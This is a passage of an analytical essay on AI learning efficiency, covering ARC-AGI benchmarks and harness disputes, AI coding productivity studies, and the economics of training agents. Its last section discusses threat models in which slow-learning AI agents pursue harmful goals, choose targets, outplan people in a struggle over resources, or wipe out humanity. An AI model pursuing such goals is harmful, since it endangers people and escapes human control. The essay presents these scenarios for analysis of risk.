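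An invented gravity puzzle shows how this works. All its grids are six cells high. In the first pair, a blue cell moves from the top row to the bottom row. The rule could be to move down five cells, to go to the bottom, or to fall until something gets in the way. In the second pair, a red cell moves from the third row to the bottom, which is only three cells, so the rule can't be to move down five. In the third pair, a grey bar crosses the fifth row, and a green cell that starts above it stops in the fourth, which leaves only the falling rule. The test grid has the same grey bar, with two yellow cells in one column above it and a gap between them. No example showed two cells falling in the same column, but most people would stack one on the other, because they expect solid things not to pass through each other. Every cell of the answer must be right, and the test-taker gets two attempts.

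That expectation is one of the priors ARC assumes. Its designers call these priors Core Knowledge, a term from developmental psychology. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists them as basic geometry, intuitive physics, and the knowledge that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The designers exclude letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also exclude pictures of keys, which gave Dubey and colleagues' players much of their advantage.

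The Foundation keeps its official test puzzles private so that nobody can memorise the answers. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but needs longer chains of reasoning. People spend about 300 seconds on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

Machines made slow progress at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of hand-coded operations. By 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that reasons at length before it answers, scored 3.0%, according to Hu and colleagues. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both sets, Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

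### How practice raises a puzzle score

Hu and colleagues built a small network that only solves ARC puzzles. They trained it on the 400 public training tasks and about 400,000 extra generated examples, roughly 1,000 per task. For each new puzzle, they trained it again for about a minute on the puzzle's few examples and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. The network solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. A combination of several such networks solved 60.4%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%.

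The researchers then tested the network without its earlier practice on other puzzles, and it scored only 26.4%. With the practice but without several built-in assumptions about images, such as that a shape keeps its identity when it moves or grows, it scored about 27%. Either change halved the score. Under Chollet's formula, both the practice and the assumptions would count against the network, but its ARC score isn't adjusted for them. The benefit of the practice was also limited, since the combined networks solved only 11.1% of ARC-AGI-2.

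Priors alone can earn part of a score too. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that looks for short rules using hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the detectors.

Language models may have had far more practice than Hu and colleagues' network. The Foundation describes how a developer could provide this practice. A model invents puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeated over millions of puzzles, this would cover the likely rules so densely that a test puzzle would require little new learning. The trained model would resemble Chollet's lookup table, but would store ways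 of reasoning instead of answers.

The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with frontier models, intentionally or not, but its published evidence is thin. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The model's training data clearly included ARC material, but ARC has been public since 2019, and a model could learn the colour code without training on millions of puzzles. It is unknown how much of any frontier model's score comes from such training.

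### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player can find out only by trying things. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the 25 public games, counts 183 levels, about seven per game.

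The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To check this, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. The 110 non-public games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should not help much.

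The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and accepted it only if at least two finished. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person can finish them all. To set the human standard for a level, the Foundation ranks only the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle person's number. If two people are in the middle, it uses the higher number.

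If h is the human number of actions on a level and a is the agent's, then

level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and h ÷ a]²

A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The formula allows a level score of up to 132%, although the Foundation's text gives the maximum as 115%. Levels are weighted by their number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The overall score is the average over all games.

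Suppose an agent completes four levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

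The weights add up to 21 and the last column to 7.06, so the agent scores 7.06 ÷ 21, or 33.6%. This is below the limit for completing four levels, which is 10 ÷ 21, or 47.6%, so the limit has no effect here. An agent that finished all six levels but took about 1.7 times as many actions as people would get the same score, so you can't tell from the score alone whether an agent was slow or got stuck.

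The test counts only actions in the game, and an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves. Like Chollet's formula, the test therefore measures how well an agent uses experience and leaves out how much computation it uses.

### Scores and test conditions

The best frontier model at the release of ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent that completed only the first level of a six-level game, at human speed, would score 4.8% on that game, so 0.50% is about what an agent would get by doing this in one game out of ten and scoring zero on the rest. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for the same model under an earlier version of the rules, which compared agents with the second-best of ten human players.

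In the paper that reported these scores, the Foundation still described it as widely recognised that AI agents would transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

Scores rose quickly over the next six months:

| Model | Date | Conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Official test | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Official test | 7.8% |
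| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Official test | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the system condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both Astra results. They come from the same 55 semi-private games, which the Foundation keeps unpublished for testing commercial models.

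The second harness grew out of a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the official test setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed older material. That is about five times 7.8%, rather than the tripling OpenAI reported, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

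Chollet replied that he would accept general settings available to every customer, as long as companies reported them clearly, but not a harness designed for ARC. The Foundation had already seen that a custom harness can produce misleading scores. One developed at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The same problem could affect the result in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, in which the software maker Strands Agents reports that score for Opus 5 with its own harness.

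TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard score of 62.7% is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players also kept their memories between moves.

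The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that its main difficulty with the Standard harness was retaining what it had learned. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score with the Standard harness. This would matter to a company deploying agents, because an agent that learns quickly but loses its working memory would have to keep relearning the job.

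Astra used actions efficiently but was still expensive to run. The 62.7% run cost about $475 a game and the 99.9% run about $340, whereas the Foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The scores also do not cover the newest systems, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi describes as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

### Whether Astra learned quickly

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model is a step change in both how efficiently it learns new environments and how well it solves them.

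*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on the previous year's competition, treats using few actions as the same thing as learning efficiently. The two overlap, but a player uses some actions to learn how a game works and others to carry out a plan. Suppose two players each need 20 actions to understand a level. One then finishes it in 30 more, while the other finds a shorter route that takes 15. Their totals are 50 and 35, although they learned equally fast. Computers are often very good at finding short routes, so some of Astra's advantage may come from better planning. ARC Prize has not published a figure that separates planning from learning.

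Astra did learn from new experience during the games, however, even though its weights did not change. Unless the test games had leaked, their rules could not have been in its training data. ARC Prize describes how Astra wrote down these rules in a compact notation of its own, along with the positions of objects and the steps of unfinished plans. In a separate experiment where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze game, added rules for combat and then for patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

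Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how Astra came to be so good at ARC-AGI-3. Its general training may have made it a fast learner of many things. Or OpenAI may have trained it on large numbers of similar games, in which case it would be like one of Harlow's monkeys late in the experiment, which solved new problems quickly when they were of a familiar kind. The Foundation tries to discount systems that developers have prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it tests commercial models through an interface that does not reveal their training data. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss the question.

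GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both sets of puzzles but only 7.8% on the games, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that its puzzle scores reflect narrow practice. A general ability to learn would probably have carried over better to the games. The harness explains some of the gap, and the games require exploration, which the puzzles do not. But even with OpenAI's preferred settings, the model scored only 38.3% on the games.

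ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a small sample of those skills. They behave the same way every time and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations. They are also short, and people who finished a game typically took about eight minutes. Astra's score is therefore good evidence about how well it learns within a session, but very little evidence about how well it would learn a job that takes months to learn.

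Astra can learn the rules of a small, self-contained world from less experience than most people need, so "slow learner" is too simple a description of the best current models. It is still unknown whether Astra could do the same in a world unlike anything it trained on.

### Charging for training and priors

A test that fully followed Chollet's definition would have to account for what each learner knew and had practised before it began. The simplest way is to fix the training data, as the BabyLM organisers do. ARC can still be used this way. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. He considers ARC far from solved as a test of data efficiency if one excludes language models, large amounts of generated data and built-in human assumptions. Such tests can compare training methods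 fairly, but they leave out the commercial agents whose effects people want to predict.

To include those agents, an evaluator would need their developers to disclose any relevant practice. Suppose a model had trained on 100,000 generated games, with 500 actions in each. That is 50 million actions, or about 900,000 for each of the 55 games in the test. But if the same practice later helped the model with a million other tasks, it would come to only about 50 actions per task. The evaluator would have to decide how many tasks to divide the practice among, and that choice could determine whether the model counted as a fast learner or an extremely slow one.

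Priors are harder to account for, because researchers can't remove the concept of an object from a finished commercial model, let alone from a person. An evaluator could change the games so that familiar assumptions no longer helped, as Dubey and colleagues did, and compare how much people and models slowed down. That would at least show which relied more on those assumptions.

Without disclosure, the best available check is to design a new format in secret and test only models that finished training before it was published. Developers could not have trained for it on purpose, although their training data might still have included something similar by chance. Each format would provide a clean test only once, because developers could generate practice material as soon as they saw it. ARC Prize is considering what its next benchmark should measure, including open-ended innovation. The same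 Astra model's first score on that benchmark, with no further training, would be better evidence of how fast it learns than its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

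## The argument that trained skills are enough to transform the economy

A company that wants an agent to process its invoices has little reason to care how fast the agent could learn an unfamiliar game. It wants the invoices done correctly and cheaply. The case that slow learners could transform the economy starts from this attitude and has four premises:

1. The economic effect of an AI system depends on what it can do and at what price, not on how it learned.
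2. Most paid work consists of common tasks, and developers can train agents for these in advance.
3. Developers can spread the cost of training over so many uses that even extremely slow learning pays off.
4. When something new comes up, the agent can learn it from material in its context, try repeatedly, or ask a person for help.

If all this holds for most paid work, agents would nearly meet Karnofsky's description of AI that can do the work of most full-time jobs, falling short because he requires the AI to work unaided. They might still be transformative by his rough definition if they needed help rarely enough.

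### What an employer pays for

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel mentions bank tellers and travel agents, whose work was predictable enough to automate long before modern AI. If a task stays the same, it doesn't matter how a machine got its skill. A cash machine learns nothing, but people use it because it is quick.

Most jobs change, though, and a salary partly pays for the employee's ability to adapt. An accountant will also handle next year's tax law and whatever software her employer switches to. An agent that matches her work today is worth less than she is unless its developer keeps retraining it. Employers also predict what people will be able to do from what they can do now, which works less well for machines. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives the example of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Human-level scores once looked like a sign of AGI, but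 models that did very well on the exam turned out to be mediocre at many other tasks. The premise about ability and price is therefore true only if "what it can do" includes tasks the buyer cannot yet list.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The officer measured productivity by pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and included logs of who used AI tools in which months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

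AI caused only part of that increase. To estimate its share, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average gain over the whole period after adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method, and one of the lower estimates was not statistically significant.

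Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At 44.3 pull requests per developer per month, $856 comes to about $19 per pull request. But if AI multiplied output by 1.46, the average developer would have submitted about 30 pull requests without it, so the extra 14 cost about $61 each. That is still much less than the roughly $500 of an engineer's time that each of the 30 would have cost, assuming an engineer costs $15,000 a month.

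These figures leave out other AI tools and the time colleagues spent checking the extra code. They are also for AI that helps an engineer, which is much cheaper than AI that replaces one, because a replacement would have to handle everything the engineer used to catch. *AI and Productivity*, LaMontagne's article on research at MIT, reports that companies are already automating tasks but that replacing workers widely would probably cost too much.

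### How much work is common enough to train for

Patel says AI companies are betting that the usual office tasks of an engineer, an analyst or an accountant are common enough for developers to bring "into distribution", which means training a model on enough similar examples that the task is no longer new to it. He thinks the growth of AI companies' revenue shows that this is enormously valuable even without human-level sample efficiency.

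A participant in the online discussion of Greenblatt's views, who briefs policymakers about AI, goes much further. He guesses that almost everything almost every human does, including the work of researchers at AI companies, consists of routine mental operations that don't require deep fluid intelligence. The cultural explanation of human generality suggests something similar. If people mostly rely on methods they were taught, a machine that had learned all those methods might rarely encounter a task it couldn't do.

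Neither argument includes a measurement, and work that is mostly routine can still include steps that are less so. An accountant sorting out the books of a bankrupt family firm does routine tasks such as reading invoices, adding up columns and making phone calls. Deciding whom to call after finding two invoices with the same number is less routine. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and each independently has a 98% chance of being one an agent has trained for. The chance that all 50 are familiar is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two-thirds of such projects contain at least one unfamiliar step. An agent trained for almost all the work in an occupation could therefore still be unable to finish most of the occupation's projects alone.

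Patel doubts that trained skills will be enough everywhere, because even software engineers, whose work people expect AI to take over first, regularly face unfamiliar problems. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable.

A comparison within the company that He and colleagues studied fits his doubt. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, and code that old tends to be full of local decisions that appear in no training data and that an engineer learns by working with it. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the researchers could not fully separate the two explanations.

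#### Work that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions whether developers could train for most tasks at all, because he argues that the necessary records do not exist. People have written a lot about negotiation, company management and politics, but they have written descriptions and advice, not records of the steps somebody took and how they turned out. Training a model on this writing is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed says there is no equivalent of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for a task such as raising money from investors.

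In Reed's example, Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion, having seen plenty of advice, but is not very good at playing it. To show how much recorded work matters, Reed asks how far coding agents would have got if the internet had never existed. He guesses that producing the training material would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most occupations now lack comparable training material.

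He concludes that better sample efficiency would not solve the problem, because even a learner a thousand times more efficient can't learn without data.

Reed also does not expect simulations to supply the missing data. An agent can practise in a simulated market only if somebody knows what the buyers want, and buyers reveal that by what they buy. Automatic grading has a similar weakness, even in programming. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. He thinks AI companies will have to put their agents to work in the real economy or recreate parts of it, perhaps by hiring factory workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He expects them to get the data eventually, but slowly and at great expense.

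Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess, and "no data" is too strong for many occupations. Companies keep emails, customer complaints, recorded calls and accounts, which often show what somebody did and what happened next. Contracts and privacy concerns may keep an AI developer from getting these records, but the developer can pay for access.

His conclusion about sample efficiency is also wrong once an agent starts work. New human negotiators don't have a million recorded negotiations to study. They learn by sitting in on a few and then leading their own, badly at first. If the only way to get data is to do the job, a learner that needs ten cases will be competent long before one that needs 10,000, so missing records make fast learning more valuable. Running many copies would help a slow learner, as it did in the insurance example, but only if the companies using the copies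 agreed to share their cases and what worked at one company also worked at the others.

### When slow learning pays for itself

Patel imagines a person with an unusual learning disability who could become a competent programmer only by reading every public repository on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Nobody would train this person, because the reading would take far longer than a career, and even after finishing it they could work on only one project at a time. An AI company can afford to train a model this way because it can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

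The cost of each use is

training cost ÷ number of uses + running cost

In the insurance example from earlier, suppose a person learns the job on 1,000 practice claims, and the training costs the insurer $22,000. She handles five claims an hour, or about 8,800 a year, and stays for five years, so her training costs $0.50 per claim. Her pay of $30 an hour adds $6, for a total of $6.50 per claim.

The agent needs 100 million practice claims, 100,000 times as many. Computing and expert marking cost $5 per claim, so training costs $500 million. After that, the agent costs $1.50 per claim to run, including correcting its mistakes.

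| Claims the agent handles | Training cost per claim | Running cost per claim | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $500.00 | $1.50 | $501.50 |
| 10 million | $50.00 | $1.50 | $51.50 |
| 100 million | $5.00 | $1.50 | $6.50 |
| 1 billion | $0.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| 10 billion | $0.05 | $1.50 | $1.55 |

The agent saves $5 on each claim before training costs, so it breaks even after $500 million ÷ $5, or 100 million claims. About 11,400 people could handle that many in a year. The more claims the agent handles after that, the less its slow learning matters. An agent that needed only a tenth as much practice would break even after 10 million claims, but once both had handled 10 billion, it would be 4.5 cents cheaper per claim.

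Whether training is profitable depends on how long it stays useful. Suppose there are 40 million claims a year and new rules force the developer to start again every two years. The slow learner then saves $400 million in each period but costs $500 million to train, so nobody would build it. The learner that needs a tenth of the practice has the same running costs but costs only $50 million to train, so it makes a profit of $350 million in each period.

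Rare work has the same problem even if it never changes. If insurers handle only 2,000 claims a year for injured racehorses, and an agent would save $50 on each, training it for that work has to cost well under $1 million to be worthwhile. People do a few tasks billions of times, but many more only a few thousand times. An agent that learns slowly can take over the common tasks at a huge profit and still never be worth training for the rest.

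The number of these rare tasks matters more than the cost of any one round of training. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers. Mechanize says each task takes an engineer about a week to build and fixes one failure of a current model. A million such fixes would take 20,000 engineers one year and, at an assumed $5,000 per engineer per week, cost $5 billion. That is not absurd for an industry whose data suppliers already earn billions of dollars a year, according to Patel. A hundred million fixes would not be feasible unless AI did most of the work.

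A reader in the discussion on Dwarkesh Patel's site objects that if every new skill needs hundreds of specialists to write examples, a shortage of specialists will limit AI companies more than a shortage of chips. Chip factories can expand, but nobody can quickly train more experts in racehorse injuries. The calculation above assumed that practice costs $5 a claim no matter how many the developer buys. A shortage of experts would raise that cost, and so raise the break-even point.

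### What remains after training

Agents have several ways to cope with tasks that training did not cover. One is to learn within the session. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, so the best current models can do this. It works best when the agent can experiment freely or when somebody has written down what it needs to know. But much of what a new employee learns in the first months is not written down, and even one mistake with an important customer may be unacceptable.

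An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Retrying helps less when the attempts aren't independent or nothing can recognise the successful one. An agent that has misunderstood the task, for example, will probably fail the same way ten times. Retries therefore work well for code that has to pass a test, but badly for work without such a test, like a speech to angry shareholders.

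That leaves people. If agents did 99% of the work and people only had to do the other 1%, each person could in principle get a hundred times as much done. This is the most optimistic form of the argument, and it ignores the time needed to check the agent's work. If s is the agent's share of the work, and checking takes a fraction c of the time that doing the work would have taken, then

gain in output per person = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s × c)

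If agents do 99% of the work (s = 0.99) and no one has to check it, the gain is a factor of 100. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the gain falls to 9.2, and even an agent that did everything would raise it only to 10. At that point better skills hardly help, and a larger gain requires people to check less of the work or check it faster.

The software company in the study by He and colleagues chose to check less. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of developers who reviewed them grew by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, and they more often approved changes without comment.

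The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes as a result, which mildly supports the view that AI can check AI. The researchers point out that the share of changes undone would not reflect defects that take longer to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain.

#### From writing code to releasing software

The same thing happens on a larger scale. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each one who started using an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. After 21 to 30 weeks, developers with the full range of tools were making 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code). They worked on about 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (the finished versions that users install).

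The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated how easily one can replace the other from the effects of autocomplete, an early tool that only suggests code as a developer types. A standard formula for such a model, with their estimates filled in, is

output = [0.75 × (previous stage)⁻³ + 0.25 × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

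where everything equals 1 before AI arrives. The negative powers make the scarcer input count for most. If the previous stage delivers unlimited work and human effort stays at 1, the first term disappears and output is 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Unlimited code therefore raises output at the next stage by 59%, and the gain shrinks again at every stage after that.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Unlimited code, formula | Agents working alongside a developer, measured |
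|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +228% (starting value) | Unlimited | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +59% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% | +20% |

According to the formula, autocomplete already brought nearly all the benefit that faster code writing alone could bring. Going from three times as much code to an unlimited amount would add less than half a percentage point to releases. Agents did better because they also took over work at later stages, such as preparing pull requests. An AI system has to cover nearly every stage of a job to transform it, so uncommon tasks matter far more than their share of working hours suggests.

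Demirer and colleagues describe their model as highly stylised. It holds human effort at each stage fixed, whereas a real company can move developers to testing and review when they spend less time writing code. The low figure for releases may also reflect only the first months of a long adjustment. Even so, the pattern supports Patel's bet on software engineers, because human effort at the later stages becomes more valuable when code is plentiful.

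#### Who does the adapting

At the software company, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, but had roughly doubled after nine months. One explanation is that the developers learned which tasks to hand over, how to describe them and where the tools tend to go wrong. If so, people supplied much of the fast learning that the agents lacked, and the agents would be less useful to a company that had dismissed its engineers.

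The other explanation is that the models improved during those months. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release saw their gains level off under two successive models, then rise sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice. The study by He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

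If output is rising because the models are better, developers are raising it by training in more skills, as the economic argument predicts. If it is rising because users are learning, trained skills are valuable mainly in combination with people who adapt quickly.

### Usefulness and transformation

In the discussion on Dwarkesh Patel's site, a reader Patel calls Nathan argues that coming models will be extremely transformative with existing technology. He compares the preoccupation with sample efficiency to building a career on fixing one's weaknesses rather than using one's strengths. Patel agrees that companies should keep improving current methods, since these deliver a lot of value. He adds that if models can be this useful without learning efficiently, models that learn efficiently would be "far scarier and wilder".

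There is good evidence that current AI is useful, but much less that it has transformed anything yet. Much of the extra software, for example, finds few users. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to around 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found that each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to try them. Either way, the ability to write software was not what limited its use.

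Studies of whole groups of workers find smaller effects than studies of those who adopt the tools. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised code contributions by only 3.6%. The data were published in January 2026, so the estimate can't reflect the most recent agents. Fisher (2025), in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, describes an earlier survey that found AI saved workers an average of 2.8% of their time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day.

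Adoption of agents is growing mainly in big companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. The survey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The share scaling agents was no higher than 12% in any single business function, and it was 3% in manufacturing. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that 37% of respondents saw some effect on earnings, the same share as the year before. These figures rely on managers' descriptions of their own companies, and "scaling" can mean almost anything beyond a trial.

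Revenue is more direct evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, and Patel is right to take it seriously, but it is a poor measure of transformation. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so an AI company with sales of $100 billion would account for less than 0.1% of it. Customers may gain considerably more than they pay, but even a gain of ten times what they pay would be under 1% of world output. In the countries that industrialised first, by contrast, income per person has risen more than tenfold since 1800.

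None of these studies could have found a change of that size. Most of them measure software, which was unusually easy to train for. The software company was also close to an ideal case, since it set no limits on AI spending and its managers pushed hard for results. Its 46% gain in pull requests is weak evidence about nursing or construction. If software made up 5% of an economy and its useful output rose by 30%, total output would rise by 1.5%.

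The small effects so far are weak evidence that trained skills could never be enough. He and his colleagues note that businesses invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but the investment raised productivity only once they had also reorganised work and trained people in new skills. Agents that can carry out long tasks are much newer, and the data in the two main studies of software end in early 2026.

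It is also unclear how much of the shortfall is due to slow learning. A company would check a fast-learning agent's work too, until it had reason to trust the agent, and greater sample efficiency would not give people more time to use new apps. The best evidence that slow learning is a limit is the small gain in old code, and that comes from one company. To find out, researchers would have to give agents work they had not been trained for and see whether the agents caught up with new employees over the following months.

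## Whether slow-learning agents could do great harm

Trained skills could be enough for destruction even if they are not enough to run an economy. A harmful agent might need to succeed only once, and its work can be crude, while an agent that does paid work has to satisfy its customers day after day.

### Large effects without fast learning

The virus that causes Covid-19 has a genome of about 30,000 letters, which would fit in an 8-kilobyte file. A single virus particle can't learn, but the disease has killed millions of people because the virus copies itself inside human bodies and spreads between them.

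Natural selection is a closer comparison for a machine trained on huge amounts of practice, since it does improve its designs, only very wastefully. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky uses two standard formulas to show how wastefully. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more children than average, in a population of N. Then

generations needed to spread to everyone = 2 ln(N) ÷ s

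chance of spreading at all = 2s

A mutation that gives a 3% reproductive advantage has a 94% chance of dying out. If it survives, it takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Features that depend on several genes are even harder to evolve. If gene B gives a 5% advantage but only to carriers of gene A, and 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

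One reader of the post replied that such a method may still be worth using if each trial takes little enough time and effort. For people, 768 generations take about 19,000 years, but bacteria that divide every half-hour get through them in 16 days. Bacteria have become resistant to many antibiotics by this kind of trial and error.

Low sample efficiency therefore doesn't limit how large an effect can be. But viruses and natural selection are not agents, so what is true of them may not apply to agents. An agent could do more damage than a virus with the same means, because it can choose a target or wait until hospitals are short of staff. On the other hand, an agent's plan has to work in the particular world it is in, and people will try to stop it.

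Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, rules out the more speculative possibilities, such as advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and the power to persuade anyone of anything. It argues that speed, an excellent memory and superior planning would still make an AI with a harmful goal dangerous, even if the AI couldn't write poems or fold clothes. The essay doesn't list fast learning among these abilities, but it does assume that the AI understands the parts of the world that matter in a struggle over resources far better than people do. Once people began to react, the AI would have to keep learning to maintain that advantage.

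### Whether a destructive approximation would be AGI

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, thinks large language models might become able to wipe out humanity without ever being AGI. He wrote this in the comments on Zvi's 2025 post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. He believes people use a particular kind of algorithm for general intelligence, and language models only approximate its results.

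Ruthenis starts with an imaginary, infinitely large flowchart that lists the right action for every possible series of observations. It would behave exactly like a general intelligence but would not be built like one. A huge but finite flowchart would behave like one only some of the time, and smaller ones would do worse. His real-life example is Cyc, a project that paid experts to write down common sense as rules for a computer. It reached 30 million rules after 2,000 person-years and about $200 million. He sees AI companies' spending on expert-written examples as the same approach on a larger scale. He thinks a language model the size of a planet could probably kill everyone, but he does not know whether one that cost a tenth of American GDP could.

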